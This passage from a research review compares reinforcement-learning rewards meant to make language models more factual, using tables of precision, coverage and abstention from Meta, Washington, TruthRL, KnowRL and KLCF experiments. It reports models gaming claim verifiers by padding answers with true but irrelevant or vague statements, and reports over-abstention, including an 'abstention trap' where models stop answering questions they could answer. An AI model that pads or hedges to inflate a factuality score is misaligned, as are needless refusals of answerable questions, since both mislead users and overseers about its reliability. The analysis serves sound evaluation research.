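The group also trained Qwen3-8B with a reward based on VeriScore, the pipeline behind the Meta reward. This lowered the share of false claims in biographies from 76.2 to 51.7 per cent, compared with 45.8 per cent for the contradiction check. But the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 54.7 to 42.2 per cent, and the researchers stopped the run after 1,000 steps, half the usual number, to prevent further damage. This resembles what happened in the Meta runs without a relevance bonus. In another variant, the reward was the share of claims that no document contradicted, and the model again learned to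 write true but less relevant statements. Both groups, using different starting models, therefore found the same kind of padding whenever the reward was a share of claims and nothing else kept the answers relevant.

The experiments also differ in the reasoning step. Qwen3-8B could already reason before answering, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had not done so until the supervised stage, which gave it a place to go through what it might know. The Meta verifier reads only the final answer, so a false statement in the reasoning does not lower the score if the model leaves it out of the answer. *FARCA* (2026) applies a reward to the reasoning itself, for questions with a known answer. The reward adds or subtracts one point for the format and one for the final answer, then adds the average support for the factual claims in the reasoning. Because this last part is an average, one claim scores as much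 as twenty equally well-supported ones. A model trained this way could improve its score by reasoning with fewer facts, provided that it still reached the right answer.

### Both rewards on the same starting models

These two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference matters. *Only Say What You Know*, by researchers at Peking University and Microsoft, comes closer because it applies both rewards to the same starting models and evaluates them the same way. It reports precision and coverage instead of raw counts. Coverage is Recall@K, capped at 1, where K is the median number of supported claims across all the models' answers on a given benchmark. The figures are averages over five benchmarks, all of which the Meta group also used.

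| | Llama-3.1-8B: precision | Llama-3.1-8B: coverage | Qwen3-8B: precision | Qwen3-8B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.9% | 67.7% | 60.2% | 79.4% |
| Meta reward | 63.0% | 80.6% | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| Contradiction check | 62.6% | 81.0% | 62.7% | 76.2% |
| Training on filtered answers | 70.4% | 79.0% | 70.8% | 73.1% |

The two rewards had almost the same effect on each model, but the models responded differently. With either reward, coverage rose by 13 points for Llama and fell slightly for Qwen. A smaller Llama model gained 10 to 12 points, and a larger Qwen model gained about one. This suggests that the starting model explains more of the disagreement between the original experiments than the reward does. Llama models do not reason before answering by default, so the researchers first had to train them to do so, much as the Meta group did. Llama also began with lower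 coverage, so it had more room to improve before reaching the cap.

However, neither reward raised precision by much, whereas both original papers reported large gains as their main result. On biographies, Qwen3-8B's precision was 30.7 per cent before training with the contradiction check and 29.6 per cent after. Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported a rise from 23.8 to 54.2. The new runs used a different model as the judge and different training prompts, taken from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They may also have been shorter or less carefully tuned, a common weakness of baselines in papers that propose a rival method. The comparison between starting models is still useful, but it comes from training runs that did not reproduce the original gains in precision.

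The rival method, in the last row of the table, shows how omission can raise precision. The researchers checked the claims in each step of a model's reasoning, labelled the steps reliable or unreliable, and told GPT-5 to rewrite the model's answer using only the reliable steps and adding nothing new. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised precision from 67.8 to 79.8 per cent, and 96 per cent of the rewritten answers added nothing to the original reasoning and answer. Training on these filtered answers and the reliability labels gave both 8-billion-parameter models a precision of about 70 per cent.

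For Qwen3-8B, precision rose by 10.6 points and coverage fell by 6.4, as one would expect if the model mainly left claims out. For Llama, coverage rose by 11.3 points, although almost everything in the filtered answers came from a model's own reasoning and answers. Some of that rise probably comes from teaching Llama to reason. In any case, a model can state many more correct claims without learning new facts from a verifier.

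### What a higher count can show about knowledge

The Meta ablation shows that the correct-claim count is only loosely tied to knowledge. The group trained the same starting model on the same prompts, with the relevance bonus in place, and got from 29.0 to 44.2 correct claims per answer by changing λ. The model with 44.2 is unlikely to have known about 50% more than the one with 29.0; the reward encouraged it to write more.

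A claim verifier also gives every claim equal weight. The claim that a person was a scientist counts as much as the year of their doctorate, so a model that adds five general statements like the first appears to have recalled five facts. The win rate gives some protection, because a judge may notice padding. But it is a crude check, since the judge gives a single verdict on the whole answer and some general statements belong in a good answer.

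A rise in correct claims is better evidence of improved access when the answers don't get longer and the judge rates them at least as highly as before. The Meta run with 32.8 correct claims meets both conditions on average over the six benchmarks. The main Meta model's biography results are also good evidence, because general truths are harder to add to a biography than to an answer about immigration law, and the judge preferred the trained model's biographies.

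The Meta experiment probably didn't teach the model these additional claims. Training went through the prompts once, with four answers to each, so the model had few chances to guess a fact it lacked, and even a lucky guess would have received only one update. The published sample prompts are also about how things work, and checking answers about beekeeping or credit-card interest can't confirm guesses about particular people's lives. The model almost certainly stored most of the 4.5 additional correct claims per biography before training, or could guess them easily.

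An unchanged average count of correct claims, as in the Washington biographies, is just as hard to interpret. The model may have kept every correct claim, or it may have lost three and gained three. Researchers could find out by matching the claims in the answers before and after training one by one. They could then ask the starting model short questions about the new claims to see whether it already knew them.

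### The verifier as measuring instrument

All of these counts come from automatic verifiers, which also supply the training reward. To help separate the two uses, the Meta group trained with its fast version of VeriScore, in which Llama-3.3-70B extracts and checks the claims, and evaluated with the original version, which uses smaller specialized models. The gain also appeared with the original version, so the trained model had not merely learned the quirks of Llama-3.3-70B. But both versions follow the same procedure, so any weakness in it affects both training and evaluation. For instance, a vague statement is easier to support with a web search than an exact one, so a model that became vaguer would score higher with both versions.

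The Washington group's reward differs more from its evaluation. The group trained the model to avoid contradictions, but measured whether the evidence supported each claim. GPT-4.1 extracted the claims and a smaller version of it checked them. A model that learns to leave out obscure details could therefore gain precision even where the details were right, because the retrieved passages may not mention them.

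The choice of verifier can affect measured precision more than training does. The Meta group measured a precision of 22.2 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Factory-Hard before training. *Only Say What You Know*, which used GPT-5 to run the VeriScore procedure, reports 58.9 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B on the same benchmark. On biographies, the figures are 25.9 and 41.4 per cent respectively. Differences in how the two groups set up the model may explain part of the gap, but the 37-point gap on Factory-Hard is larger than the 32.6 points that the Meta group gained from training on that benchmark. Counts from different papers are therefore not comparable, and a change within one paper is more informative than any single value.

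People could settle some of these doubts by checking a sample of answers, but Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have anyone do so. They list this as a limitation and attribute it to cost, citing an estimate by Min and colleagues of 4 dollars per answer. At that price, checking both the starting and trained models' answers to all 183 biography prompts would have cost about 1,500 dollars.

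## Short questions with and without the option to abstain

Short factual questions have known answers, so a grader can compare the model's name or date with the correct one without first extracting claims. Researchers can also test the model both before and after training, once requiring an answer to every question and once permitting "I don't know". If training only teaches the model to withhold doubtful answers, some wrong answers should become abstentions when abstaining is allowed, while accuracy should stay the same when an answer is required.

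Papers often emphasize a different figure, accuracy on attempted questions, which is the number of correct answers divided by the number of answers given. It rises whenever a model skips questions it would have got wrong, so an increase could come from either withholding answers or better recall.

### The paired test on PopQA and GPQA

Chen, Asai and colleagues ran the paired test on Qwen3-8B, the model they had trained on chatbot prompts with the contradiction check. They used PopQA, a set of short questions about more and less popular subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. They published the share of wrong answers, the accuracy on attempted questions and, after training, the share of abstentions. The other shares can be calculated from these. On PopQA before training, for example, the model answered 71.2 per cent of the questions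 wrongly, which was 77.7 per cent of its attempts. It therefore attempted 91.6 per cent of the questions and got 20.4 per cent of them all right.

| Qwen3-8B | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Abstained | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |
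| Forced-answer accuracy | 20.2% | 20.6% | 48.2% | 48.8% |

After training, the model's accuracy on the PopQA questions it attempted nearly doubled, but it answered slightly fewer questions correctly overall. Its best guesses were about as accurate as before. Apart from the lost correct answers, this is what we would expect if the model had learned to withhold wrong answers.

The PopQA percentages fit a test of 500 questions, which would mean that wrong answers fell from 356 to 134, correct answers fell from 102 to 90, and abstentions rose from 42 to 276. If the model had chosen its 234 extra abstentions at random from the questions it previously answered, it would have lost about 52 correct answers instead of 12. It was therefore fairly good at identifying doubtful answers.

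The model lost few correct answers by abstaining. It got 103 questions right when it had to answer and 90 when it could abstain. If it gave the same answers to the questions it attempted in both runs, only 13 of its 276 abstentions, or about 5 per cent, replaced a correct answer. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) measured this directly for a version of Qwen3-8B that answered from retrieved documents. When forced to answer the questions it had declined, it was right 10.9 per cent of the time, compared with 53.8 per cent on the questions it chose to answer.

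The same estimate for GPQA gives 17 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among four options. Either the declined questions tend to mislead the model, or it did slightly worse on the other questions when told to guess.

Chen, Asai and colleagues also ran both tests on the versions of Qwen3-8B that they had trained in other ways.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | PopQA: wrong, may abstain | PopQA: forced-answer accuracy | GPQA: wrong, may abstain | GPQA: forced-answer accuracy |
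|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.2% | 20.2% | 50.0% | 48.2% |
| Supervised, on its most factual answers | 70.4% | 20.4% | 50.0% | 47.9% |
| Preference pairs | 65.2% | 18.6% | 49.1% | 47.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, general quality score | 68.8% | 19.2% | 48.0% | 52.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore reward | 43.6% | 19.6% | 41.1% | 47.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, contradiction check | 26.8% | 20.6% | 28.3% | 48.8% |

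On PopQA, the share of wrong answers varies by 44 points across these models, while forced-answer accuracy varies by only 2. The VeriScore row matters most for the disagreement over long answers, because that reward resembles the one the Meta group used to raise its correct-claim count. In these tests, it cut wrong answers by more than a third but did not improve the model's best guesses. The only sizeable gain in forced-answer accuracy, 4 points on GPQA, came from a reward for general quality rather than factual accuracy, and that reward made the model's long answers less accurate.

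### Rewards that treat abstention separately

The contradiction check gives an abstention the same reward as a correct answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above one half. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using a language model to compare each answer with the known one. The training questions came from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and the test questions came from CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The last two require a model to combine several facts.

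Their main result, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5 to 19.4 per cent on CRAG, comes from tests that put retrieved documents in the prompt. Tests without documents are more relevant to what a model knows. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks and includes results for a two-way reward, which gave −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers.

| Without retrieved documents | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
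|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Two-way reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |

With the three-way reward, Llama replaced wrong answers with abstentions and lost almost no correct answers. Qwen lost nearly a fifth of its correct answers, and more than half on MuSiQue.

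The two-way reward gives a rough substitute for a forced-answer test, because the models trained with it answered almost every question. Their share of correct answers rose by 4.6 points for Llama and 5.9 for Qwen. Part of this gain must come from guessing at questions that the starting models had declined. If the starting models had done as well on those questions as on the ones they answered, which is a generous assumption, their forced-answer accuracy would have been about 38 per cent for Llama and 27 for Qwen. Compared with those figures, Llama's gain disappears and Qwen's falls to 1.6 points. Qwen's remaining gains are almost all on HotpotQA (5 points) and MuSiQue (4 points), where practice in combining facts could help as much as better recall of each fact.

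With the three-way reward, GRPO teaches abstention by comparing each response's reward with the average for its group. If a group contains two wrong answers, one correct answer and one abstention, the average reward is −0.25, so the abstention has an advantage of +0.25. An abstention's advantage is positive whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones in its group, and negative when correct ones outnumber wrong ones. With the two-way reward, an abstention never scores higher than a wrong answer, and abstention soon disappeared in the experiments of Wei and colleagues.

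This mechanism can also stop a model from improving. According to *KARL* (2026), groups with only wrong answers and abstentions dominate early in training and can push a model into an "abstention trap", in which accuracy stops rising or even falls. *KARL* therefore trains in two stages, first exploring what the model can answer and then adjusting when it abstains.

### Checking the claims in the reasoning

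*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used a method closer to the claim verifiers for long answers. GPT-4o-mini split a model's reasoning into claims and checked them against Wikipedia, and the share of supported claims became part of the reward. The model also received 2 points for a correct final answer and 1 for a refusal, lost 1 for a wrong answer, and gained or lost 1 for its format. Ignoring the reward for the reasoning, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the chance of being right is above two thirds.

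The group trained two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models, Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on factual questions from existing datasets. It then tested them on 300 questions each from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and its Chinese counterpart. The published rates correspond to whole numbers of questions.

| Out of 300 questions | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Refused, before → after |
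|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, SimpleQA | 7 → 6 | 229 → 181 | 64 → 113 |
| DeepSeek, SimpleQA | 5 → 5 | 234 → 173 | 61 → 122 |
| Skywork, Chinese SimpleQA | 27 → 22 | 201 → 157 | 72 → 121 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese SimpleQA | 18 → 20 | 205 → 175 | 77 → 105 |

Wrong answers fell in every row, and correct answers hardly changed. The trained models still answered about 60 per cent of the English questions and got 97 per cent of those wrong, even though the reward favoured refusing nearly all of them.

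A second evaluation casts doubt on Ren and colleagues' argument that their models learned where their knowledge ends. The group sampled five answers to each question, with some randomness, and averaged the results. Refusals rose sharply again, but accuracy on attempted questions barely changed on SimpleQA (from 7.5 to 7.3 per cent for Skywork and from 4.9 to 5.5 for DeepSeek) and fell on the Chinese questions (from 11.0 to 10.3 for Skywork and from 10.2 to 8.4 for DeepSeek). If the models had mainly refused questions they would have got wrong, this accuracy would have risen. On the Chinese questions, both models lost more than half of their correct answers.

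Checking the claims did little to reduce wrong answers. For the DeepSeek model, adding the claim score to a reward based only on format raised wrong answers on SimpleQA from 222 to 242 out of 300. Adding a score for the final answer instead of the claim score lowered them to 182, and adding both lowered them to 173. Changing the reward for refusing from 1 to −1 raised wrong answers to 236.

Supervised training on answers written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, raised the number of correct answers on SimpleQA from 7 to 30 for Skywork and from 5 to 23 for the DeepSeek model, although wrong answers also rose slightly. The training questions came from other datasets, so most of this gain probably reflects better access to stored facts. These models could therefore answer more questions correctly than they did after reinforcement learning, which left the number flat.

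Ren and colleagues did not run a forced-answer test. They say false refusals are hard to measure because researchers can't easily find out what a model knows. Their closest measure is accuracy on a hard subset of GPQA, which rose by 5 points for Skywork and fell by 4 points for the DeepSeek model.

### Gains and losses that cancel

Forced-answer accuracy can stay level while individual answers change. On PopQA, the trained Qwen3-8B got two more questions right than the starting model. It may have gained 2 and lost none, or gained 30 and lost 28. If 40 questions switched between right and wrong, chance alone would typically move the difference by about 6 questions, so the test could easily miss a real change of 2 points.

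Wrong answers fell by 44 points, so an undetected gain of 3 points in the model's best guesses could explain only a small part of the drop. A more serious possibility is that large gains and losses cancelled out, but this would have to happen on PopQA for all five training methods, which seems unlikely.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning with a language model as judge, a model can stop answering a whole category of question because the judge wrongly rejected as few as twelve answers. Neither overall accuracy nor the abstention rate reveals the loss. When the researchers kept the model from refusing, it still gave the answers. Forced-answer tests are therefore more useful when researchers break the results down by category, and more useful still when they compare the model's answers before and after training, question by question.

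### Correct answers lost to abstention

The number of correct answers a model loses depends largely on the reward. In experiments with Llama on CRAG, this time with retrieved documents, Wei and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Chance of being right above which answering pays | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
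| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 removed 6.1 points of correct answers and 3.6 of wrong ones. The answers the model gave up were right about 63 per cent of the time, which is below the 75 per cent needed to justify answering under the new reward. Lowering the reward to −0.5 brought back 7.5 points of wrong answers and only 1.1 of correct ones, so the extra answers were mostly wrong guesses.

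If the reward favours answering only at an accuracy far above what a model can reach, the model may stop answering altogether. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters that solved about 70 per cent of the school mathematics problems it attempted. With a penalty that favoured answering only above 90 per cent accuracy, the model's accuracy rose to about 80 per cent in one run and 77 in another. In both runs it then stopped answering within 80 training steps. A faulty grader can have the same effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with simple rules, the share of CRAG questions answered correctly fell from 48.8 per cent for the starting model to zero for the trained one.

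Under the contradiction check, the KL penalty keeps a model answering, so the loss of 12 answers on PopQA depends on the particular penalty and stopping point used. Longer training could have led to more lost answers.

### From short questions to long answers

A model can state more correct claims in long answers even when its forced-answer accuracy stays flat, because it can get better at choosing which facts to include. A short question specifies the fact, but a long answer leaves the model free to choose facts it knows well. This could explain some of the rise in correct claims in the Meta biographies.

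In a long answer, a model can also be less specific instead of abstaining. If it is unsure of a birth year, it can write "in the early 1920s", which a claim verifier may accept but a short-question test would probably count as wrong or as an abstention. Short questions therefore miss one way in which precision can rise.

The Washington experiment is the only one of these three to train on open-ended prompts and test the same model on both long answers and short questions. Training cut false claims in biographies by 76 per cent and correct claims by 2 per cent. On PopQA, it cut wrong answers by 62 per cent and correct answers by 12 per cent. The short-question results therefore matched the direction of both changes in the biographies but overstated the loss of correct claims. Wei and colleagues and Ren and colleagues trained on short questions and measured factual accuracy on them too, so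 their results provide no direct evidence about long answers.

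## Rewards that pay for coverage as well as accuracy

The Meta group's detail term rewarded answers for making more supported claims, but it counted central and trivial claims equally. Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning (KLCF), which Li and colleagues published in September 2025 and revised in 2026, instead rewards the specific facts that the starting model produced in at least one of several trial answers. It is therefore a fairly direct test of whether training can make a model state more of what it knows.

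### How the checklist reward works

The main experiments start from Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters that has had only pretraining. Before any reinforcement learning, the researchers show it ten example answers and have it answer each of about 13,000 questions eight times, with enough randomness that the answers differ. A fine-tuned model then splits the answers into claims. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compares each claim with ten documents from a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia and labels it supported, contradicted or undecided. A filter removes duplicates and claims that matter little to the question, and the remaining supported claims form the checklist. On average, a question yields 38 supported claims, and 11 remain on the checklist.

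The researchers also use the labels to train a truthfulness model, a copy of the pretrained model that reads a single claim and estimates, without looking anything up, whether it is true. On 3,000 test claims, half of them true, the truthfulness model was right 83.5 per cent of the time. The pretrained model was right 81.0 per cent of the time with only a few examples in its prompt, so it could already recognize most false claims of the kind it makes. This explains how a model can learn to omit false claims without receiving any new facts.

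The truthfulness model is less reliable in practice than its 83.5 per cent test accuracy suggests, because most of the claims it assesses are true. Of the claims that could be checked against Wikipedia, about 552,000 were supported and 26,000 contradicted. If the model makes errors on these claims at the same rate as in the test, at least three-quarters of those it classifies as false are true. A reward based on it alone would discourage much correct detail.

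Reinforcement learning then uses GRPO, with eight rollouts per question and no searches. Another fine-tuned model compares each answer with the checklist and counts the items that the answer states correctly (C), contradicts (X) or leaves out (M). With T as the average truthfulness score of all the claims in the answer, the reward is

R = w₁·C/(C + X + M) + w₂·C/(C + X) + w₃·T + 0.1·Q + length term + format term.

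The first fraction measures how much of the checklist the answer covers, and the second measures how accurate it is on the items it attempts. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ sum to 1. Q is a general quality score from a separate model trained on human preferences. It replaces a KL penalty, which Li and colleagues consider unsuitable when training starts from a model without instruction training. The length term is zero for answers of up to 850 tokens, then falls steadily to −1 at 2,048.

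Suppose, as an invented example, that an answer has 30 claims with an average truthfulness score of 0.9, and that it states six of the 11 checklist items correctly, contradicts one and omits four. With the researchers' preferred weights (¼, ¼ and ½), the three factual terms come to 0.80. If the model attempts one of the missing items, its expected reward rises when its chance of getting the item right is above about 0.59. This assumes that a wrong attempt contradicts the checklist and that the truthfulness score equals the chance of being right. A claim that isn't on the checklist affects only the truthfulness average, so adding one raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 0.9. The reward therefore encourages the model to state listed facts that it is only moderately sure of, while still discouraging other doubtful claims.

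### Results for the 14-billion-parameter model

The researchers compared KLCF with GRPO using a FActScore reward, which depends only on precision. They also ran both methods on a distilled model, a version of Qwen2.5-14B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the outputs of its larger reasoning model. LongWiki questions are drawn from Wikipedia articles, and LongFact questions call for detailed answers about objects. Coverage is measured with K = 32 on LongWiki and K = 64 on LongFact.

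| Qwen2.5-14B | Biographies: precision | LongWiki: coverage | LongWiki: precision | LongFact: coverage | LongFact: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 46.8% | 0.661 | 43.5% | 0.614 | 68.5% |
| Pretrained, KLCF | 61.2% | 0.681 | 55.2% | 0.776 | 70.4% |
| Distilled | 48.7% | 0.503 | 53.2% | 0.403 | 76.0% |
| Distilled, FActScore reward | 57.6% | 0.472 | 64.7% | 0.406 | 78.0% |
| Distilled, KLCF | 55.7% | 0.663 | 59.7% | 0.668 | 78.3% |

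When training started from the pretrained model, GRPO with the FActScore reward raised LongFact coverage only from 0.614 to 0.634, while KLCF raised it to 0.776. KLCF also produced gains in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

The two rewards differ most clearly on the distilled model, which was trained with the same algorithm under both. Multiplying coverage by K gives a rough number of supported claims per answer, and dividing that by precision gives the total number of claims. These figures are approximate because coverage stops counting at K and precision is an average over answers. On LongWiki, the distilled model started with about 16 supported and 14 unsupported claims per answer. Training with the FActScore reward left about 15 and 8, so the model mostly dropped unsupported claims. Training with KLCF left about 21 and 14, so it added supported claims without reducing the unsupported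 ones.

Distillation had made the model state fewer correct facts. KLCF raised the distilled model's LongWiki coverage to 0.663, almost the same as the 0.661 that the pretrained model reached with ten examples in its prompt. KLCF also raised the LongFact coverage of the instruction-tuned version, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, from 0.412 to 0.686, while precision rose from 78.8 to 80.8 per cent. Much of what KLCF adds to fine-tuned models therefore looks like knowledge that they had stopped stating.

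Offline training with the same rewards had much less effect. Training the distilled model on preference pairs picked by KLCF score raised LongFact coverage only from 0.403 to 0.432. Online training can reinforce a slightly fuller answer, then sample from the updated model and reinforce an even fuller one.

### Changing the weights

The researchers also trained the pretrained model with six settings of the three weights and counted the untrained model as a seventh, with all weights at zero. The table lists the weights in the order of the formula: checklist coverage, checklist accuracy and truthfulness.

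| Weights | Biographies: precision | LongWiki: coverage | LongWiki: precision | LongFact: coverage | LongFact: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 46.8% | 0.661 | 43.5% | 0.614 | 68.5% |
| ⅓, ⅔, 0 | 48.8% | 0.678 | 42.4% | 0.729 | 67.2% |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 55.7% | 0.695 | 49.0% | 0.748 | 68.9% |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 57.5% | 0.692 | 51.2% | 0.781 | 70.6% |
| ¼, ¼, ½ (preferred) | 61.2% | 0.681 | 55.2% | 0.776 | 70.4% |
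| 0, ⅓, ⅔ | 69.5% | 0.434 | 67.9% | 0.642 | 76.1% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6% | 0.369 | 72.4% | 0.633 | 79.3% |

With the truthfulness score alone, biography precision reached 69.6 per cent, the highest in the table, but LongWiki coverage fell to 0.369. With the preferred weights, biography precision was about eight points lower, but LongWiki coverage was 0.681, slightly above the pretrained model's.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, coverage drops sharply only in the two runs that give checklist coverage no weight. As the truthfulness weight rises from 0 to ½, LongFact coverage increases from 0.729 to 0.776, and LongWiki coverage hardly changes. This differs from the steady trade-off they describe, in which more weight on truthfulness raises precision and lowers coverage. They tested no coverage weights between ¼ and zero, so it is unclear how small the weight could be before the model starts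 leaving out what it knows.

Converting the scores into approximate claims per answer separates the two effects.

| Supported / unsupported claims | LongWiki | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 21 / 27 | 39 / 18 |
| Truthfulness only | 12 / 5 | 41 / 11 |
| Preferred weights | 22 / 18 | 50 / 21 |

Rewarding truthfulness alone led the model to omit claims. On LongWiki, it dropped about 23 unsupported claims and nine supported ones. On LongFact, it dropped seven unsupported claims and kept its supported ones, probably because it knows more about everyday objects than about the subjects of Wikipedia articles. Adding the checklist restored the supported claims on LongWiki and added about ten on LongFact, but it also brought back some of the unsupported ones. On LongFact, the preferred model made slightly more unsupported claims than the pretrained model. Its precision rose there only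 because it wrote more and most of the additions were true.

Leaving claims out and stating more known facts are therefore separate effects, and the reward weights control how much of each a run produces. Every checklist item had appeared in at least one of eight samples, so the model could already produce it before training. KLCF led the model to state more of these facts, but the fuller answers do not show that the facts became easier to recall. Li and colleagues tested only long answers, so forced-answer accuracy may not have changed.

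### Where the extra claims come from

Other parts of the reward also affect coverage. During training, answers grew from about 100 tokens to about 700, and the share of the checklist they covered rose from about 0.4 to 0.75. The 850-token limit left room for this growth. The general quality score rose from 0.1 to 0.8, which at its weight of 0.1 adds about 0.07 to the reward, nearly as much as the 0.09 gained from checklist coverage. If the quality model scores fuller answers higher, this term could have led to longer answers even without a checklist. Every ablation run kept the term, so the ablation doesn't show how much it contributed. The run on the instruction-tuned model replaced the quality score with a KL penalty and still gained a lot of coverage, so the quality score is not essential.

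The 2026 revision includes a more informative control that trains the model with the FActScore reward for accuracy plus a reward for the number of claims. This achieved most of the coverage gain without telling the model which facts it could produce.

Coverage scores can count filler, meaning claims that evidence supports but that do not address the question, and they depend on the choice of K. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems from an attempt to reproduce five other factuality methods, including the Meta reward. For every method that wrote long answers, 178 to 223 of the 490 biography answers contained filler. On general factual questions, a relevance filter cut the starting model's supported claims from 19.9 to 15.9 per answer. That cut is an upper limit, because two human annotators agreed with only 55 per cent of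 the filter's removals. Changing K shifted the combined score for coverage and precision by more than 0.1 on identical answers.

The study did not include KLCF, so none of this measures the filler in KLCF's answers. KLCF's checklist rewards only facts that the filter judged important, so it should encourage less filler than a plain count does. But a safe, irrelevant claim still raises the truthfulness average slightly, and Recall@K counts it in full. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for checklist-based rewards. A statement counts towards precision only if it is both correct and necessary, so padding lowers the score even when it is true.

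Amatya and colleagues also could not fully reproduce the published results of any of the five methods. When they trained all five on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, none improved substantially on the starting model. Their training runs were shorter than the originals (the Meta method ran for a tenth of the published number of steps) and changed only a small set of added weights, so the result is stronger evidence that the gains are fragile than that they don't exist. KLCF's own evaluation is not fully independent either, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both labelled the claims for the checklists and the truthfulness model and judged the claims in the final tests.

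Li and colleagues give an example that shows both better access to knowledge and padding. Asked about the lawyer Amal Clooney, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave her date of birth as 18 April 1978, her Oxford college as St Edmund Hall and her American law school as Columbia. After KLCF training, the model correctly gave 3 February 1978, St Hugh's and New York University. It also dropped the false claim that she moved to England at 13. But the new answer was several times longer, and much of the added text was general, such as a remark that she often speaks at international forums.

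### Facts outside the checklist

KLCF cannot show whether a model can learn new facts, because its checklist contains only facts that the starting model produced. A model that correctly guessed a fact missing from all eight samples would gain only through the truthfulness score, which comes from a copy of the same pretrained model that has no better information about the answer. Li and colleagues did not set out to teach new facts, and they list the restriction to the model's internal knowledge as a limitation.

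A checklist from another source could include facts the model never stored. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, list required and optional points for each question. They then trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model with GRPO on 4,000 prompts, half of which came with a document to answer from. The first reward was 1 if every factual sentence in the answer was supported and 0 otherwise. The second was the share of the checklist the answer covered, with required points making up most of the score. The third combined both with a small bonus for beating the starting model's answer.

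| Average over four tests | Qwen3-4B: fully supported answers | Qwen3-4B: checklist covered | Qwen3-4B: claims | Llama 8B: fully supported answers | Llama 8B: checklist covered | Llama 8B: claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 |
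| Combined | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |

Rewarding support alone led both models to include less in their answers, rewarding coverage alone led them to include more but with less support, and combining the rewards improved both coverage and support. The KLCF ablation showed the same pattern with other model families and a different kind of checklist.

Biographies are the most informative of the four tests, because the researchers ran them with and without the subject's Wikipedia article in the prompt. With the article, training the 8-billion-parameter model on the checklist alone raised coverage from 0.642 to 0.910, according to one of the two judges. Without the article, training nearly doubled the number of claims the model wrote, from 13.9 to 26.6, but coverage stayed at 0.094 according to the same judge and barely changed according to the other, from 0.011 to 0.013.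 The corresponding figures for Qwen3-4B are hard to interpret, because the starting model's published coverage of 0.439 is far above that of every trained version (0.064 to 0.081).

The training prompts were not biographies, so the model had no opportunity to learn these facts by guess-and-confirm. It learned to write more, which raised coverage when the facts were in its context but not when it had to recall them from its parameters. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge of the people limits results on this test, and that improving them would take better knowledge of those people, retrieval, or training designed for the task.

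## Recall of facts that were kept out of training

Three groups trained models on one set of short factual questions and tested them on different questions. All three reported gains on facts that the training was not meant to cover.

In these experiments, the model answers a question, such as who composed a piece of music, and gets a reward if its answer matches a known one. The experiments use no claim verifier, so nothing extracts claims from a long text or looks up evidence. The reward depends on a single fact rather than dozens of claims, and the model can't replace a hard fact with an easier one. Declining to answer gets no more reward than a wrong answer, so a guess never scores lower than declining.

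All three groups used GRPO or a close variant, and the model's only feedback was a score for its own answer. Training with claim verifiers can use the same algorithm and kind of feedback, so the results show how much verdicts can improve recall under favourable conditions. Training on long answers may improve recall much less. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the contradiction check, its forced-answer accuracy on PopQA rose from 20.2 to 20.6 per cent. Yang and colleagues rewarded short correct answers and raised PopQA accuracy by 5 to 8 points in three models of similar size.

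### Keeping the test facts apart

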